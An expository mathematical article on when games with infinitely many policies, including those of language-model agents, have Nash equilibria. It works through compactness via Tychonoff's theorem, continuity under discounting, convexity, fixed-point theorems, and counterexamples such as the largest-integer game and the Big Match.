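# Existence of equilibria among agents with infinitely many policies: Tychonoff's theorem, fixed-point theorems and learned policies

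## Games, policies and the four premises of the existence argument

In game theory, the mathematical study of agents whose results depend on one another's choices, a Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each agent such that no agent can earn more by changing only its own strategy. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many agents and finitely many options has at least one. Economists have built on that theorem, and AI researchers use the concept to study how several learning systems will behave once each has adapted to the others.

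Such systems often fall outside Nash's theorem, because a system that sets a price or keeps interacting with no fixed end has infinitely many strategies. The usual argument for extending the theorem to these systems has four premises: the space of strategies is compact, payoffs are continuous, best replies form convex sets, and a suitable fixed-point theorem applies. The argument is short and valid, but a given group of agents may not satisfy its premises, and an infinite game that breaks one of them may have no equilibrium.

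### Matching pennies and Nash's theorem

Two agents, Even and Odd, each lay down a penny, heads or tails, without seeing the other's. If the pennies match, Odd pays Even 1, and if they differ, Even pays Odd 1. An agent's payoff is the amount it earns. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because the losing agent would have won by turning over its own coin. In the lecture notes *Nash Equilibrium*, Blume uses this game to show that a finite game can lack an equilibrium when agents cannot randomise.

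Now let Even play heads with probability p and Odd with probability q. Even's expected payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), and Odd's is the negative of that. If q is above ½, Even does best by always playing heads, but then Odd does best by always playing tails, so Even does best by switching to tails, and so on. The only equilibrium is p = q = ½, where each player's expected payoff is zero whatever it does, so neither has a reason to change.

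Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved in about a page that every finite game has an equilibrium if agents can randomise. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gave a second proof, which uses a rule for adjusting any probabilities the agents might be using. For each agent and each option, the rule calculates how much more the agent would earn by always playing that option, counting a loss as zero. It adds this gain to the option's probability, then rescales the agent's probabilities so that they sum to 1. In matching pennies, if Even plays heads with probability 0.8 and Odd with probability 0.6, Even earns 0.12 on average and would earn 0.2 by always playing heads. The gain is 0.08, so Even's probability of heads rises from 0.8 to 0.88/1.08, or about 0.81.

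This adjustment varies continuously with the probabilities, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some choice of strategies unchanged. Nash showed that such a choice must be an equilibrium. Among the options an agent uses, at least one earns no more than the agent's average, so its gain is zero. If any other option had a positive gain, the rescaling would lower the probability of the zero-gain option, but the adjustment leaves these strategies unchanged. So every gain is zero, and no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy.

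### Histories, policies and mixed strategies

Players in a single round of matching pennies have no past to react to, but most agents of interest act many times. A *history* is everything an agent has observed and done up to the moment it must act, and a *policy* is a rule that gives, for each history, a probability for each action. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which compares the vocabulary of game theory with that of reinforcement learning (the training of AI systems by reward), defines a policy this way. It lists "self-play fixed point" as the reinforcement-learning term for Nash equilibrium. *SOM* (2026) applies the same framework to agents built on language models, and also includes the agent's past rewards in the history.

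A *mixed strategy* differs from a policy in that the agent draws one complete deterministic plan at random before play and then follows it. In two rounds of matching pennies, each agent has five histories, the empty one at the start and four at the second round, one for each possible outcome of the first. A policy therefore consists of five numbers, the probability of heads at each history. A deterministic plan fixes heads or tails at all five, so there are 2⁵ = 32 plans, and a mixed strategy is a list of 32 probabilities. Nash found the same excess of parameters in a three-player poker game, where several mixed strategies produced identical behaviour, and thought it more satisfactory to work with what the 1951 paper calls "behavior parameters", which are essentially policies.

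Every mixed strategy has a policy that reaches each point of the game with the same probabilities if and only if the game has perfect recall, meaning that no agent ever forgets what it has observed or done. Harold Kuhn proved this in 1953, and *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (Foo and Schipper, 2025) starts from his result. Textbooks usually prove only the "if" direction. An example illustrates the "only if" direction. Suppose an agent lays down two pennies in turn and, at the second, cannot remember which side of the first it showed. A mixed strategy can still make the coins match by choosing at random beforehand between heads twice and tails twice. A policy chooses each side independently, with probability p of heads on the first coin and q on the second. To give the same result it would need pq = ½ and (1 − p)(1 − q) = ½, hence p + q = 1, but two probabilities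 that sum to 1 have a product of at most ¼.

Some AI papers use these terms differently. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a policy a "pure strategy", even if it randomises at every step, and calls a probability distribution over policies a "mixed strategy". The paper also uses an "empirical game", which consists of a finite list of policies with payoffs that the researchers estimate by simulation. Nash's theorem applies to any such game because the list is finite. In an equilibrium of the empirical game, no agent gains by switching to another policy on the list, but an agent might gain by switching to one of the infinitely many policies that are not on it.

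### Three ways a game becomes infinite

An agent may have infinitely many actions. A price, a steering angle and a whole number of any size are all examples.

An agent may have only two actions and still face infinitely many histories. In matching pennies repeated forever, an agent can face 4 different histories at round two, 16 at round three and 64 at round four, and the total over all rounds is infinite. *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) studies endless games like this, in which the players condition their actions on a growing common record. A single observation can also give an agent infinitely many histories. *All Games Have Equilibria* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) discusses a game in which one player picks a number between 0 and 1, and the other sees it and responds with a number from the same interval. The second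 player's strategies are all the functions from the interval to itself.

Finally, there may be infinitely many agents, as in models that idealise a very large population. Khan and colleagues call a game infinite if it has infinitely many players, if some player has infinitely many actions, or both. Infinitely many histories count as infinitely many actions when a whole plan is treated as a single action. The three cases are still worth separating in an existence proof, because they make different premises harder to satisfy.

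### The largest-integer game

A game with infinitely many actions may have no equilibrium. In one example, two agents each name a whole number, and the agent with the larger number wins 1 from the other. If the numbers are equal, neither wins anything. Khan and colleagues trace this game to Wald's *Generalization of a theorem by v. Neumann* (1945).

That it has no equilibrium in fixed numbers is plain, since an agent that has not won can always name a larger one. Randomising does not help either, and neither does a lower standard. An *approximate equilibrium* is a choice of strategies from which no agent can gain more than a small stated amount, ε, by deviating alone. In symbols, following *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026), each agent's value V(π) satisfies V(π) ≥ V(π′) − ε for every joint policy π′ that differs from π only in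 that agent's part. The largest-integer game has no approximate equilibrium for any ε below 1:

1. Let an agent use any probability distribution over the whole numbers. The probabilities sum to 1, so the total probability of the numbers from N upwards shrinks towards zero as N grows.
2. For any δ > 0, the opponent can therefore pick an N that is larger than the agent's number with probability above 1 − δ. Naming N earns the opponent more than 1 − 2δ on average.
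3. So against any strategy whatever, the other agent can earn as close to 1 as it likes.
4. In an approximate equilibrium, then, each agent must already earn at least 1 − ε. The two payoffs sum to zero, so 0 ≥ 2(1 − ε), and ε is at least 1.

If an agent names 1 with probability ½, 2 with probability ¼, 3 with probability ⅛ and so on, an opponent that always names 11 beats it with probability 1,023/1,024. If the agent puts more weight on large numbers, the opponent only has to name a higher one. At ε = 1, the definition of ε-equilibrium is so loose that two agents who both name 1 satisfy it.

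In the largest-integer game, each player's chance of winning depends on who commits first. Holzman (2023), in *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games*, studies a version in which player 1 wins ties. Player 2 can hold player 1's chance of winning below any positive number if player 1 has to fix its distribution first, but player 1 can push that chance as near to 1 as it likes if player 2 has to go first. In a finite game the order makes no difference if the players may randomise. Holzman also considers two-player games in which every outcome is a win for one side. He proves that the order makes no difference in such a game, or in any smaller game formed by deleting options, exactly when none of these games is a copy of the largest-integer game.

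Step 1 uses the usual rule that probabilities add up over infinitely many separate cases. Khan and colleagues drop that rule and find equilibria here, but these equilibria rely on an unfamiliar kind of random choice.

### Topology, compactness, continuity and convexity

Naming what went wrong in the largest-integer game requires a notion of closeness between strategies. A *topology* specifies which strategies count as close, and so what it means for a sequence of strategies to converge. The same sequence can converge under one topology and not under another. In endless matching pennies, let policy n play heads for the first n rounds and tails ever after. If policies are compared one history at a time, this sequence converges to "always heads", because at any given history the two agree once n is large enough. If they are instead compared by their largest difference at any history, the sequence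 does not converge, because every policy n is as far from "always heads" as a policy can be.

A space is *compact* if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a point of the space. (In very large spaces the definition needs nets, a generalisation of sequences.) The interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints is compact. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … does not converge, for example, but its subsequence 0, 0, 0, … does. The whole numbers are not compact, because no subsequence of 1, 2, 3, … converges. The set of mixed strategies in the largest-integer game is not compact either, since no subsequence of "certainly 1", "certainly 2", "certainly 3", … converges to a probability distribution. Compactness and continuous payoffs together guarantee that an agent has a best reply. An agent that earns x for choosing x does best by choosing 1 if it can pick any number from 0 to 1, but it has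 no best choice if 1 is excluded.

A payoff is *continuous* if it converges whenever the strategies do. In matching pennies, a shift of 0.01 in one agent's probability of heads changes the payoffs by at most 0.02. Khan and colleagues give an example of a payoff that jumps. Customers are spread evenly along a street from 0 to 1 and go to the nearer of two shops. The first shop must locate between 0 and 0.8, the second between 0.8 and 1. When the second shop is at 0.8, the first attracts nearly 80% of the customers if it stands just to the left of 0.8, but 50% if it stands at 0.8 exactly, so it has no best location. The game has no equilibrium in the ordinary sense, but for every positive ε it has an approximate one, in which the first shop stands very slightly to the left of 0.8 and the second stands at 0.8.

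A set is *convex* if it contains every weighted average of any two of its points, meaning every point on the straight line between them. The set of all probabilities of heads, from 0 to 1, is convex, but the set {heads, tails} is not.

### The four premises

An agent's best replies are the strategies that earn it the most against what the others are doing. The *best-reply map* takes a choice of strategies, one per agent, to the set of strategies that are best against it. A fixed point of this map is a choice of strategies that belongs to its own set of best replies. Every agent is then doing as well as it can against the rest, and that is a Nash equilibrium. The existence argument looks for such a point:

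1. The space of strategies is compact. For policies over infinitely many histories the standard tool is Tychonoff's theorem, on products of compact spaces.
2. Payoffs are continuous, in the same topology that makes the space compact.
3. Whatever the other agents do, each agent's set of best replies is convex.
4. A fixed-point theorem of Kakutani's type applies to the best-reply map.

Therefore the map has a fixed point, and the game has a Nash equilibrium.

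Compactness and continuity together ensure that best replies exist, and that a limit of best replies is a best reply to the limit, which Kakutani's theorem requires. The fourth premise adds that the strategy space is itself convex, and that the theorem covers spaces of its kind. The version in Blume's notes assumes finitely many dimensions, but a policy over infinitely many histories has a coordinate for each history. *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* (Glicksberg, 1952) removed that restriction. The phrase "in the same topology" in the second premise matters because a stricter notion of closeness lets fewer sequences converge, which makes continuity easier to satisfy and compactness harder.

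Each premise can hold while another fails. In the largest-integer game, mixed strategies form a convex set, and a small shift of probability changes the expected payoffs only a little, but the space is not compact and best replies do not exist. In the game with two shops, the sets of locations are compact but the payoff jumps. Khan and colleagues recount a 1957 example by Sion and Wolfe in which two commanders divide their forces between two battlefields, and the larger force wins each battlefield. The options form a compact interval, but the payoffs jump wherever forces are equal, and for some positive values of ε not even an approximate equilibrium exists.

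The third premise fails in a game where two agents each choose a number between 0 and 1 without randomising. One agent, the chaser, wants the squared distance between the numbers to be small, and the other, the runner, wants it to be large. The space is compact and convex and the payoffs are continuous, but when the chaser picks ½, the runner's best replies are 0 and 1 and nothing in between, so they don't form a convex set. No equilibrium exists, because the chaser always wants to match the runner's number and the runner then always wants to change it. If the agents can randomise, there is an equilibrium in which the runner picks 0 or 1 with equal probability, the chaser picks ½, and the expected squared distance is ¼. Matching pennies without randomising violates only the fourth premise. The space {heads, tails} is compact because it is finite, payoffs on it are trivially continuous, and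 each best reply is a single point and so convex. But the space itself is not convex, so Kakutani's theorem does not apply.

A game can have an equilibrium even when a premise fails. An example is the largest-integer game with one more option, "infinity", which beats every number and ties with itself. The set of options is now compact, because 1, 2, 3, … converges to infinity, but the payoff is discontinuous, because every whole number loses to infinity while infinity ties with itself. The game still has an equilibrium in which both agents name infinity, since neither can gain by naming anything else.

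## Compactness: what Tychonoff's theorem says about a space of policies

The first premise of the existence argument, compactness, concerns only the agents' policies, not their payoffs. For an agent with infinitely many histories, it holds in one natural topology on the policy space and fails in another.

### A policy as a point in a product

Some agents, such as language models, write text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has K tokens, an agent's behaviour at a given history is a list of K probabilities that sum to 1. The set of all such lists is a *simplex*. It is a line segment for two tokens, a triangle for three, and in general has K − 1 dimensions.

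A policy picks one point of the simplex for each history, so the set of all policies is a product with one copy of the simplex per history, just as the plane is a product of two lines. We write this set as Π = ∏ₕ Δ(V), where V is the vocabulary, Δ(V) is the simplex and h runs over the histories. Two rounds of matching pennies have five histories, and the simplex is the interval from 0 to 1, so Π is a five-dimensional cube. In endless matching pennies, Π is a cube with infinitely many dimensions, known as the Hilbert cube.

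In the *product topology*, policies converge when their probabilities converge at each history separately. Another policy is near π in this sense if it gives similar probabilities at some finite list of histories, whatever it does at the rest.

*Tychonoff's theorem*: any product of compact spaces, however many, is compact in the product topology.

The Soviet mathematician Andrey Tychonoff proved this for products of intervals in 1930 and stated it in general in 1935. A simplex is compact because it is a closed and bounded set in finitely many dimensions, so Π is compact too. *DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies the theorem in this way to groups of language-model agents. Each agent's history consists of its private observations, its own actions, the messages on a shared public record and its rewards. *DICE* assumes finitely many possible observations and actions, so each agent has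 only countably many histories, meaning that one can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The vocabulary has to be finite because Tychonoff's theorem requires every factor of the product to be compact. In the largest-integer game, the only factor is the set of mixed strategies, which is not compact.

### The diagonal proof

When there are countably many histories, an elementary argument can replace Tychonoff's theorem. List the histories as h₁, h₂, h₃, …, for example shortest first and alphabetically within each length, and take any sequence of policies.

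1. At h₁ the policies give a sequence of points in the simplex. Every bounded sequence in finitely many dimensions has a convergent subsequence (the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem), so some subsequence of the policies, S₁, converges at h₁.
2. For the same reason S₁ has a subsequence S₂ that converges at h₂. It still converges at h₁, because thinning out a convergent sequence does not change its limit. Continue in this way to S₃, S₄ and so on.
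3. Form a new sequence D from the first member of S₁, the second member of S₂, the third of S₃, and so on. From its kth member onwards, D is a subsequence of Sₖ, so it converges at hₖ. Since k was arbitrary, D converges at every history.
4. At each history the limit consists of K non-negative numbers. They sum to 1, because a finite sum of limits is the limit of the sums. The limits therefore make up a policy, and D converges to it in the product topology.

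Step 3 is necessary because infinitely many rounds of thinning could leave nothing. If each Sₖ dropped the first member of the one before, no policy would belong to all of them.

The proof finds a convergent subsequence, and in a metric space (one whose topology comes from a distance) that is all compactness requires. The policy space is such a space. Keremedis, Tachtsis and Wajch (2021), in *Countable products and countable sums of compact metrizable spaces*, give the standard distance for a countable product. Applied to policies, it is

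d(π, π′) = Σₙ dₙ(π, π′) / 2ⁿ,

where dₙ is the distance between the two policies at hₙ. Here dₙ can be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of tokens, which never exceeds 1. Two policies that agree at the first N histories are then at most 2⁻ᴺ apart, whatever they do afterwards. Conversely, if d is below ε/2ⁿ, the policies differ by less than ε at hₙ. So d shrinks to zero exactly when the differences shrink to zero at each history separately. Listing the histories in another order changes the distances but not which sequences converge.

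*Compactness of any Countable Product of Compact Metric Spaces in Product Topology* (2021) uses a related argument based on total boundedness, which means that for any tolerance some finite set of points comes within that tolerance of every point in the space. In endless matching pennies with a tolerance of 0.01, one such set consists of the policies whose probability of heads is a multiple of 0.004 at each of the first six histories and ½ everywhere else. There are 251⁶ of them, about 2.5 × 10¹⁴. Every policy is within 0.002 of one of these at each of the first six histories, and the remaining histories add at most ½ × 2⁻⁶, or about 0.008, to the distance.

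### Compact in one topology and not in another

With infinitely many histories, the policy space is not compact under the stricter comparison, which measures the distance between two policies by their largest difference at any history. Suppose the agent has two actions, and let policy n play action 1 at history n and action 2 everywhere else. Any two of these policies, m and n, are at distance 1, the greatest possible, because at history m policy m certainly plays action 1 and policy n certainly plays action 2. The members of a convergent sequence must eventually come close to one another, so no subsequence of these policies converges.

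In the product topology the whole sequence converges. At any given history, every policy numbered higher than that history plays action 2, so the limit is "never play 1". In the weighted distance d, policy n is 2⁻ⁿ from that limit. The product topology treats late policies as close to the limit because, on any fixed, finite list of histories, all sufficiently late policies agree with it. Whether they also earn similar payoffs depends on the second premise.

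Xie and colleagues prove compactness in the product topology. To study a rule under which agents favour better actions without ever playing them exclusively, they switch to the metric that takes the largest difference over all possible histories, including ones that never arise in play. If the rule is random enough, it brings any two joint policies closer by a fixed factor in this metric, so it has exactly one fixed point. That conclusion requires only completeness, meaning that every sequence whose terms eventually stay arbitrarily close to one another has a limit. The space is complete in this metric even though it is not compact.

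Some papers prove compactness in the largest-difference metric, or in the closely related maximum norm, but they assume finitely many states. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider cooperating agents that respond only to the current state of their environment, with finitely many states and actions. They show that each agent's set of policies is closed and bounded, and therefore compact. This is correct in finitely many dimensions, where the same sequences converge under both ways of measuring closeness. With infinitely many histories, the set of policies is still closed and bounded, but the sequence above has no convergent subsequence. Kuba and colleagues also require every action to have at least some small probability η, but this would not make the set compact. If policy n plays action 1 with probability 1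 − η at history n and with probability η elsewhere, any two of the policies are still 1 − 2η apart.

### Finitely many agents and bounded context windows

Combining the policy spaces of finitely many agents does not call for Tychonoff's theorem. If each space is compact, one can pass to a subsequence along which the first agent's policies converge, then to a further subsequence for the second agent, and so on through the last. With uncountably many histories, the same argument works with nets, which the next part explains. Infinitely many agents call for the theorem because their joint strategies again form an infinite product, as Kosowsky (2023) points out in *Nash Equilibrium and Axiom of Choice Are Equivalent*.

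We don't need the theorem for a language model with a bounded context window either, though this is less obvious. Such a model responds only to the most recent tokens, up to some maximum number. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million, there are about 10 to the power 5,000,000 possible histories, including those shorter than the window. Because this number is finite, the model's policy space is a closed and bounded set in finitely many dimensions. It is therefore compact by the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, in both the largest-difference metric and the product topology.

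In the largest-difference metric this compactness has little practical content. Only finitely many policies now play action 1 at exactly one history, but there are about 10 to the power 5,000,000 of them, and any two are at least 1 apart. A sequence in this space must have terms that come close together, but possibly only after that many terms.

However, an agent that responds only to its last million tokens behaves the same way after any two pasts that agree on those tokens. It therefore lacks perfect recall, and its best replies may no longer form a convex set. A modeler must choose between full histories, which preserve perfect recall but give an infinite product, and windows, which give a finite product but lose perfect recall.

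Xie and colleagues use full histories and assume perfect recall. They say that the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, also models how long-range influence fades when a context is cut short. This fits only loosely, because discounting lowers the weight of rewards far in the future, while a bounded window removes the distant past from the information the agent can use. For example, an agent could give heavy weight to rewards a year away even after its instructions have dropped out of its window.

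### Uncountably many histories

If an observation can be any real number, the agent has uncountably many histories. Suppose an agent sees a number x between 0 and 1 and then plays action 1 or action 2. Its policies are all the functions that assign to each x a probability of playing action 1. This space is still compact in the product topology by Tychonoff's theorem, but the diagonal proof no longer applies because it requires a list of all the histories.

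Its conclusion about subsequences fails as well. Let policy n play action 1 if the nth binary digit of the observation x is 1, and action 2 if the digit is 0. Take any subsequence, say the policies numbered 2, 5, 11 and so on. Some x has the digits 1, 0, 1, 0, … at those places. At that x, the policies in the subsequence alternate between the two actions, so the subsequence does not converge.

A compact space can behave like this because, with uncountably many histories, convergent sequences don't determine the product topology. A *net* generalises a sequence by letting the indices come from any ordered collection in which every two indices have a common later one, instead of only the whole numbers. A net of policies converges to π if, for any finite list of histories and any tolerance, all members from some index onwards are within that tolerance of π at those histories.

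For example, let the indices be the finite sets F of numbers between 0 and 1, and count a set as later than the sets it contains. Any two finite sets then have a common later one, their union. Let the policy with index F play action 1 if the observation x is in F, and action 2 otherwise. This net converges to "always play 1", because for any finite list of observations, every policy whose F contains the list plays action 1 at all of them. No sequence of these policies has that limit, because the finite sets in a sequence together contain only countably many numbers. Some x therefore lies outside all of them, and every policy in the sequence plays action 2 at that x.

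In general, a space is compact if every net in it has a subnet (the counterpart of a subsequence) that converges to a point of the space. The digit policies have a convergent subnet, but its limit can be a non-measurable function, which is too irregular to have an expected payoff.

One proof of Tychonoff's theorem extends the diagonal idea to nets. Call a choice of probabilities at some of the histories a partial limit if the net keeps coming back arbitrarily close to it, at any finite number of those histories at once. If a partial limit leaves out a history, some subnet converges to the partial limit at the histories it covers. Because the simplex is compact, a further subnet also converges at the missing history, which extends the partial limit by one history. One could repeat this step for each history in turn if the histories could be listed. When they can't be, the proof uses Zorn's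 lemma, which guarantees a partial limit that has no further extension. Such a partial limit must cover every history, so it is a policy, and some subnet converges to it.

### How much of the axiom of choice the theorem needs

Zorn's lemma is equivalent to the *axiom of choice*, the assumption that for any collection of non-empty sets, some function picks one member from each. Equivalently, a product of non-empty sets is never empty. The other standard axioms of set theory imply this for finitely many sets, but not for infinitely many sets when there is no rule for making the picks.

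Shizuo Kakutani, whose fixed-point theorem appears in the fourth premise, conjectured that Tychonoff's theorem implies the axiom of choice. *The Tychonoff product theorem implies the axiom of choice* (Kelley, 1950) proved this in two pages. The proof starts from a collection of non-empty sets and adds the same extra element, A, to each. Suppose each enlarged set has a topology in which it is compact and the original set is closed, meaning that it contains the limits of its own convergent nets. By Tychonoff's theorem, the product of the enlarged sets is compact. For each original set, the points of the product that have a member of that set in its place form a closed set. Any finitely many of these closed sets have a point in common, since a point can have members of the corresponding original sets in their places and A everywhere else. Because the product is compact, all of the closed sets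 then have a point in common. That point has a member of the original set in every place, so it is a choice function.

Kelley's proof contained a mistake. It used the topology whose nonempty open sets are those that leave out only finitely many points, in which an infinite original set is not closed. Kum (2003), in *A Correction of Kelley's Proof*, repairs the argument with a topology with just four open sets: the empty set, {A}, the original set and the whole enlarged set. Some change of this kind was unavoidable because, according to Schechter (2006) in *Kelley's specialization of Tychonoff's Theorem*, compactness for products of the spaces Kelley used is equivalent to the Boolean prime ideal theorem, which is strictly weaker than the axiom of choice.

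Proving that a policy space is compact does not require the full strength of Tychonoff's theorem. A simplex is Hausdorff, meaning that any two distinct points have disjoint neighbourhoods, whereas in Kum's topology no open set separates two members of the same original set. For products of compact Hausdorff spaces, Tychonoff's theorem is equivalent to the Boolean prime ideal theorem, which is weaker than the axiom of choice and is enough even for uncountably many histories. The axiom of choice is also not needed to show that policies exist, since giving every action the same probability at every history is a policy.

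For countably many histories and a fixed vocabulary, proving compactness requires no form of the axiom of choice. Muranov, in *Tychonoff's Theorem minus the Axiom of Choice*, proves this for the Hilbert cube, the policy space of endless matching pennies. Every non-empty closed set of numbers between 0 and 1 has a smallest member, so the proof can always take that member instead of invoking the axiom. The diagonal proof can likewise take the smallest available limit, token by token, and the earliest policies that approach it. Keremedis and colleagues list a more general theorem that covers countably many copies of any one simplex.

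Countability alone is not enough to prove that a product of compact spaces is compact without the axiom of choice. In a 2006 post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Blass notes that a countable product of copies of {0, 1, 2} is compact without the axiom. If the factors are arbitrary three-point sets, one must first choose a labelling of each one's points, and compactness is no longer provable without some form of the axiom. Keremedis and colleagues report that compactness for all countable products of compact metric spaces is equivalent to being able to choose one point from each of countably many such spaces. *Compactness of any Countable Product of Compact Metric Spaces in Product Topology* therefore goes too far in concluding that the countable case never needs the axiom. A token-generating agent avoids the difficulty because its vocabulary is the same at every history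 and its tokens are already numbered.

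## Continuity: when close policies earn close payoffs

Continuity, the second premise of the existence argument, requires policies that differ only at late histories, and so are close in the product topology, to earn similar payoffs. The premise holds if rewards are discounted by a fixed factor at every step, because late steps then have little effect on the total. It can fail if agents care about their long-run average reward, and then an exact equilibrium may not exist.

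### Discounted payoffs

Suppose that several agents act in steps 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each has finitely many possible actions and observations, and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. With a discount factor γ below 1, an agent's expected payoff under the joint policy π is

V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where rₜ is its reward at step t. To prove that V is continuous in the product topology, split the sum after the first H steps.

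1. Whatever the policies are, the rewards after the first H steps contribute at least 0 and at most γᴴ + γᴴ⁺¹ + … = γᴴ/(1 − γ). This bound shrinks to zero as H grows.
2. Only finitely many histories can arise in the first H steps. The probability of any particular course of events over those steps is a product of action probabilities, one per agent per step, and of the environment's own probabilities, which do not depend on the policies. The expected payoff from the first H steps is a finite weighted sum of such products. It is therefore a polynomial in finitely many coordinates of π, and polynomials are continuous.
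3. Now let the joint policies πₖ converge to π in the product topology. Given a tolerance ε, choose H so that the bound in step 1 is below ε/2. From some k onwards the payoffs from the first H steps also differ by less than ε/2, so V(πₖ) is within ε of V(π).

With γ = 0.9, the steps after the first 66 together change the payoff by less than 0.01, because 0.9⁶⁶/0.1 is about 0.0096. With γ = 0.999, the same bound holds only after the first 11,508 steps.

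The payoff difference over the first 66 steps also has an explicit bound. Suppose that, at every history in those steps, each agent's action probabilities under the two joint policies are within δ of each other in total variation. One can then simulate both joint policies with shared random numbers so that, until the runs diverge, each agent chooses the same action in both with probability at least 1 − δ at each step. With N agents, the runs have diverged by the end of step t with probability at most N(t + 1)δ, so the expected rewards at step t differ by at most that much. The discounted sum of these differences is at most Nδ/(1 − γ)², which is 200δ for two agents and γ = 0.9. If δ is 0.00005, the first 66 steps contribute at most 0.01 to the payoff difference and the later steps less than 0.01, so the payoffs differ by less than 0.02 in all. However, matching pennies has about 1.8 × 10³⁹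 histories in the first 66 rounds, so nobody could check the condition one history at a time.

The proof uses the bound on rewards and the discount factor in step 1, and the finite sets of actions and observations in step 2. If an observation can be any real number, infinitely many histories are possible after the first observation, and step 2 fails. The agents may have different discount factors, since the proof treats one payoff at a time. Xie and colleagues also assume discounting in the model where they prove that groups of language-model agents have an equilibrium.

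The proof does not require geometric discounting. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (Neyman, 2026) studies games in which the agents' actions determine both their rewards and the next state of a shared environment. Each agent may value a stream of rewards by any weights that sum to 1 and never increase from one stage to the next. With finitely many states and actions, payoffs are still continuous in the product topology, because the weights sum to 1, so the late stages together carry little weight. If the weights are proportional to 1/t², for example, the first 61 stages carry more than 99% of the total.

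### A stopping problem with no best policy

Without discounting, even a single agent can lack a best policy. Suppose an agent decides at each step 1, 2, 3, … whether to stop. The payoff is n/(n + 1) for stopping at step n and 0 for never stopping. The agent has one history per step ("not stopped yet"), so a policy is a list of stopping probabilities, and the policy space is again the compact Hilbert cube.

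Stopping at step n earns n/(n + 1), and never stopping earns 0. As n grows, the policy "stop at step n" converges to "never stop", but its payoff converges to 1. A policy that stops at step n with probability pₙ earns the sum of pₙ·n/(n + 1), which is below 1 because every n/(n + 1) is below 1. So for any policy, stopping at some sufficiently late step earns more.

If the payoff is also multiplied by 0.9 at each step, stopping at step n is worth 0.9ⁿ·n/(n + 1). This is greatest at n = 3, where it is about 0.547, and then falls towards 0, the payoff of never stopping. For a general discount factor γ, the best stopping step is about 1/√(1 − γ), which is near 100 when γ is 0.9999 and grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

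A best policy can still exist if the payoff jumps up at the limit instead of down. If never stopping had a payoff of 2, the payoff would still be discontinuous, but never stopping would be the best policy. A payoff is *upper semicontinuous* if it never jumps down at a limit. On a compact space, this guarantees that a single agent has a best policy.

The agent in the original problem can still get as close to 1 as it likes, and with several agents one can look for approximate equilibria. Their existence is hard to prove when any agent can end the game. Shmaya and Solan proved in 2004 that two-player stopping games have an ε-equilibrium for every positive ε. *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration* (2026) extends this to three players. It also covers any number of players if, roughly, each stage brings a fresh random signal with a continuous distribution. Without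 such signals, the question is open for four or more players. The difficulty comes entirely from the infinite horizon, because players could reason backwards if there were a fixed last stage.

### The Big Match

In 1957 Gillette described a two-player game that game theorists now call the Big Match. At each stage player 2 chooses left or right, and player 1, without seeing the choice, either waits or commits. Player 1 receives the following amounts from player 2:

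| | Player 2 chooses left | Player 2 chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 waits | 0, and play goes on | 1, and play goes on |
| Player 1 commits | 1 now and at every later stage | 0 now and at every later stage |

Player 2 can hold player 1 to an average of ½ by tossing a fair coin at every stage.

When the payoff is a discounted average with weights that sum to 1, player 1 can secure ½ by committing with probability (1 − γ)/(2 − γ) at every stage. This probability is 1/11 when γ is 0.9 and 1/101 when γ is 0.99. With γ at 0.9, player 1 earns (10/11) × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × ½) = ½ against right and 1/11 + (10/11) × (0.9 × ½) = ½ against left. As γ approaches 1, these policies converge to "always wait", which earns nothing against a player 2 that always chooses left.

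Now suppose player 1 cares only about its average payoff over an endless game. No rule that ignores player 2's past choices guarantees it a positive average. Such a rule fixes in advance the probability of committing at each stage, so for any δ > 0 there is a stage after which player 1 commits with probability below δ. Player 2 can choose right at every stage up to that one and left at every later stage. Player 1 then gets 0 unless it commits after that stage, so its expected payoff is at most δ.

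Blackwell and Ferguson showed in 1968 that player 1 can come as close to ½ as it likes if it responds to the past. *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2019) describes a strategy that does this. Player 1 commits with probability 1/(m + M + 1)², where m is the number of times player 2 has chosen right minus the number of times it has chosen left, and M is a fixed whole number. With M = 9, the probability is 1/100 at the first stage. Player 1 becomes more likely to commit when player 2 often chooses left, because committing gives a high payoff against left, and less likely when player 2 often chooses right, because waiting already gives a high payoff. The strategy guarantees a long-run average payoff of M/(2(M + 1)), which is 0.45 for M = 9.

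No strategy secures ½ exactly:

1. Suppose one did, and that after some run of stages in which player 1 has only waited, it commits with probability x > 0.
2. Player 2 can make the choices that lead to this point, choose right once, and toss a fair coin from then on. Player 1's long-run average is then (1 − x)/2, which is below ½.
3. So x must be 0 after every such run, which means that player 1 never commits. But then player 2 can choose left forever, and player 1 earns 0.

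In an equilibrium of a zero-sum game, each player's strategy must guarantee the value of the game, which is ½ in the Big Match. This game therefore has no Nash equilibrium under long-run averages, although it has an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0.

The successful strategies need unbounded memory, because m can be any whole number. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025) proves that if player 1 has only a fixed number of memory states, which player 2 can also observe, then player 1 cannot guarantee any positive amount in the long run, even with a clock. This result applies to an agent that responds only to a bounded window of the public record.

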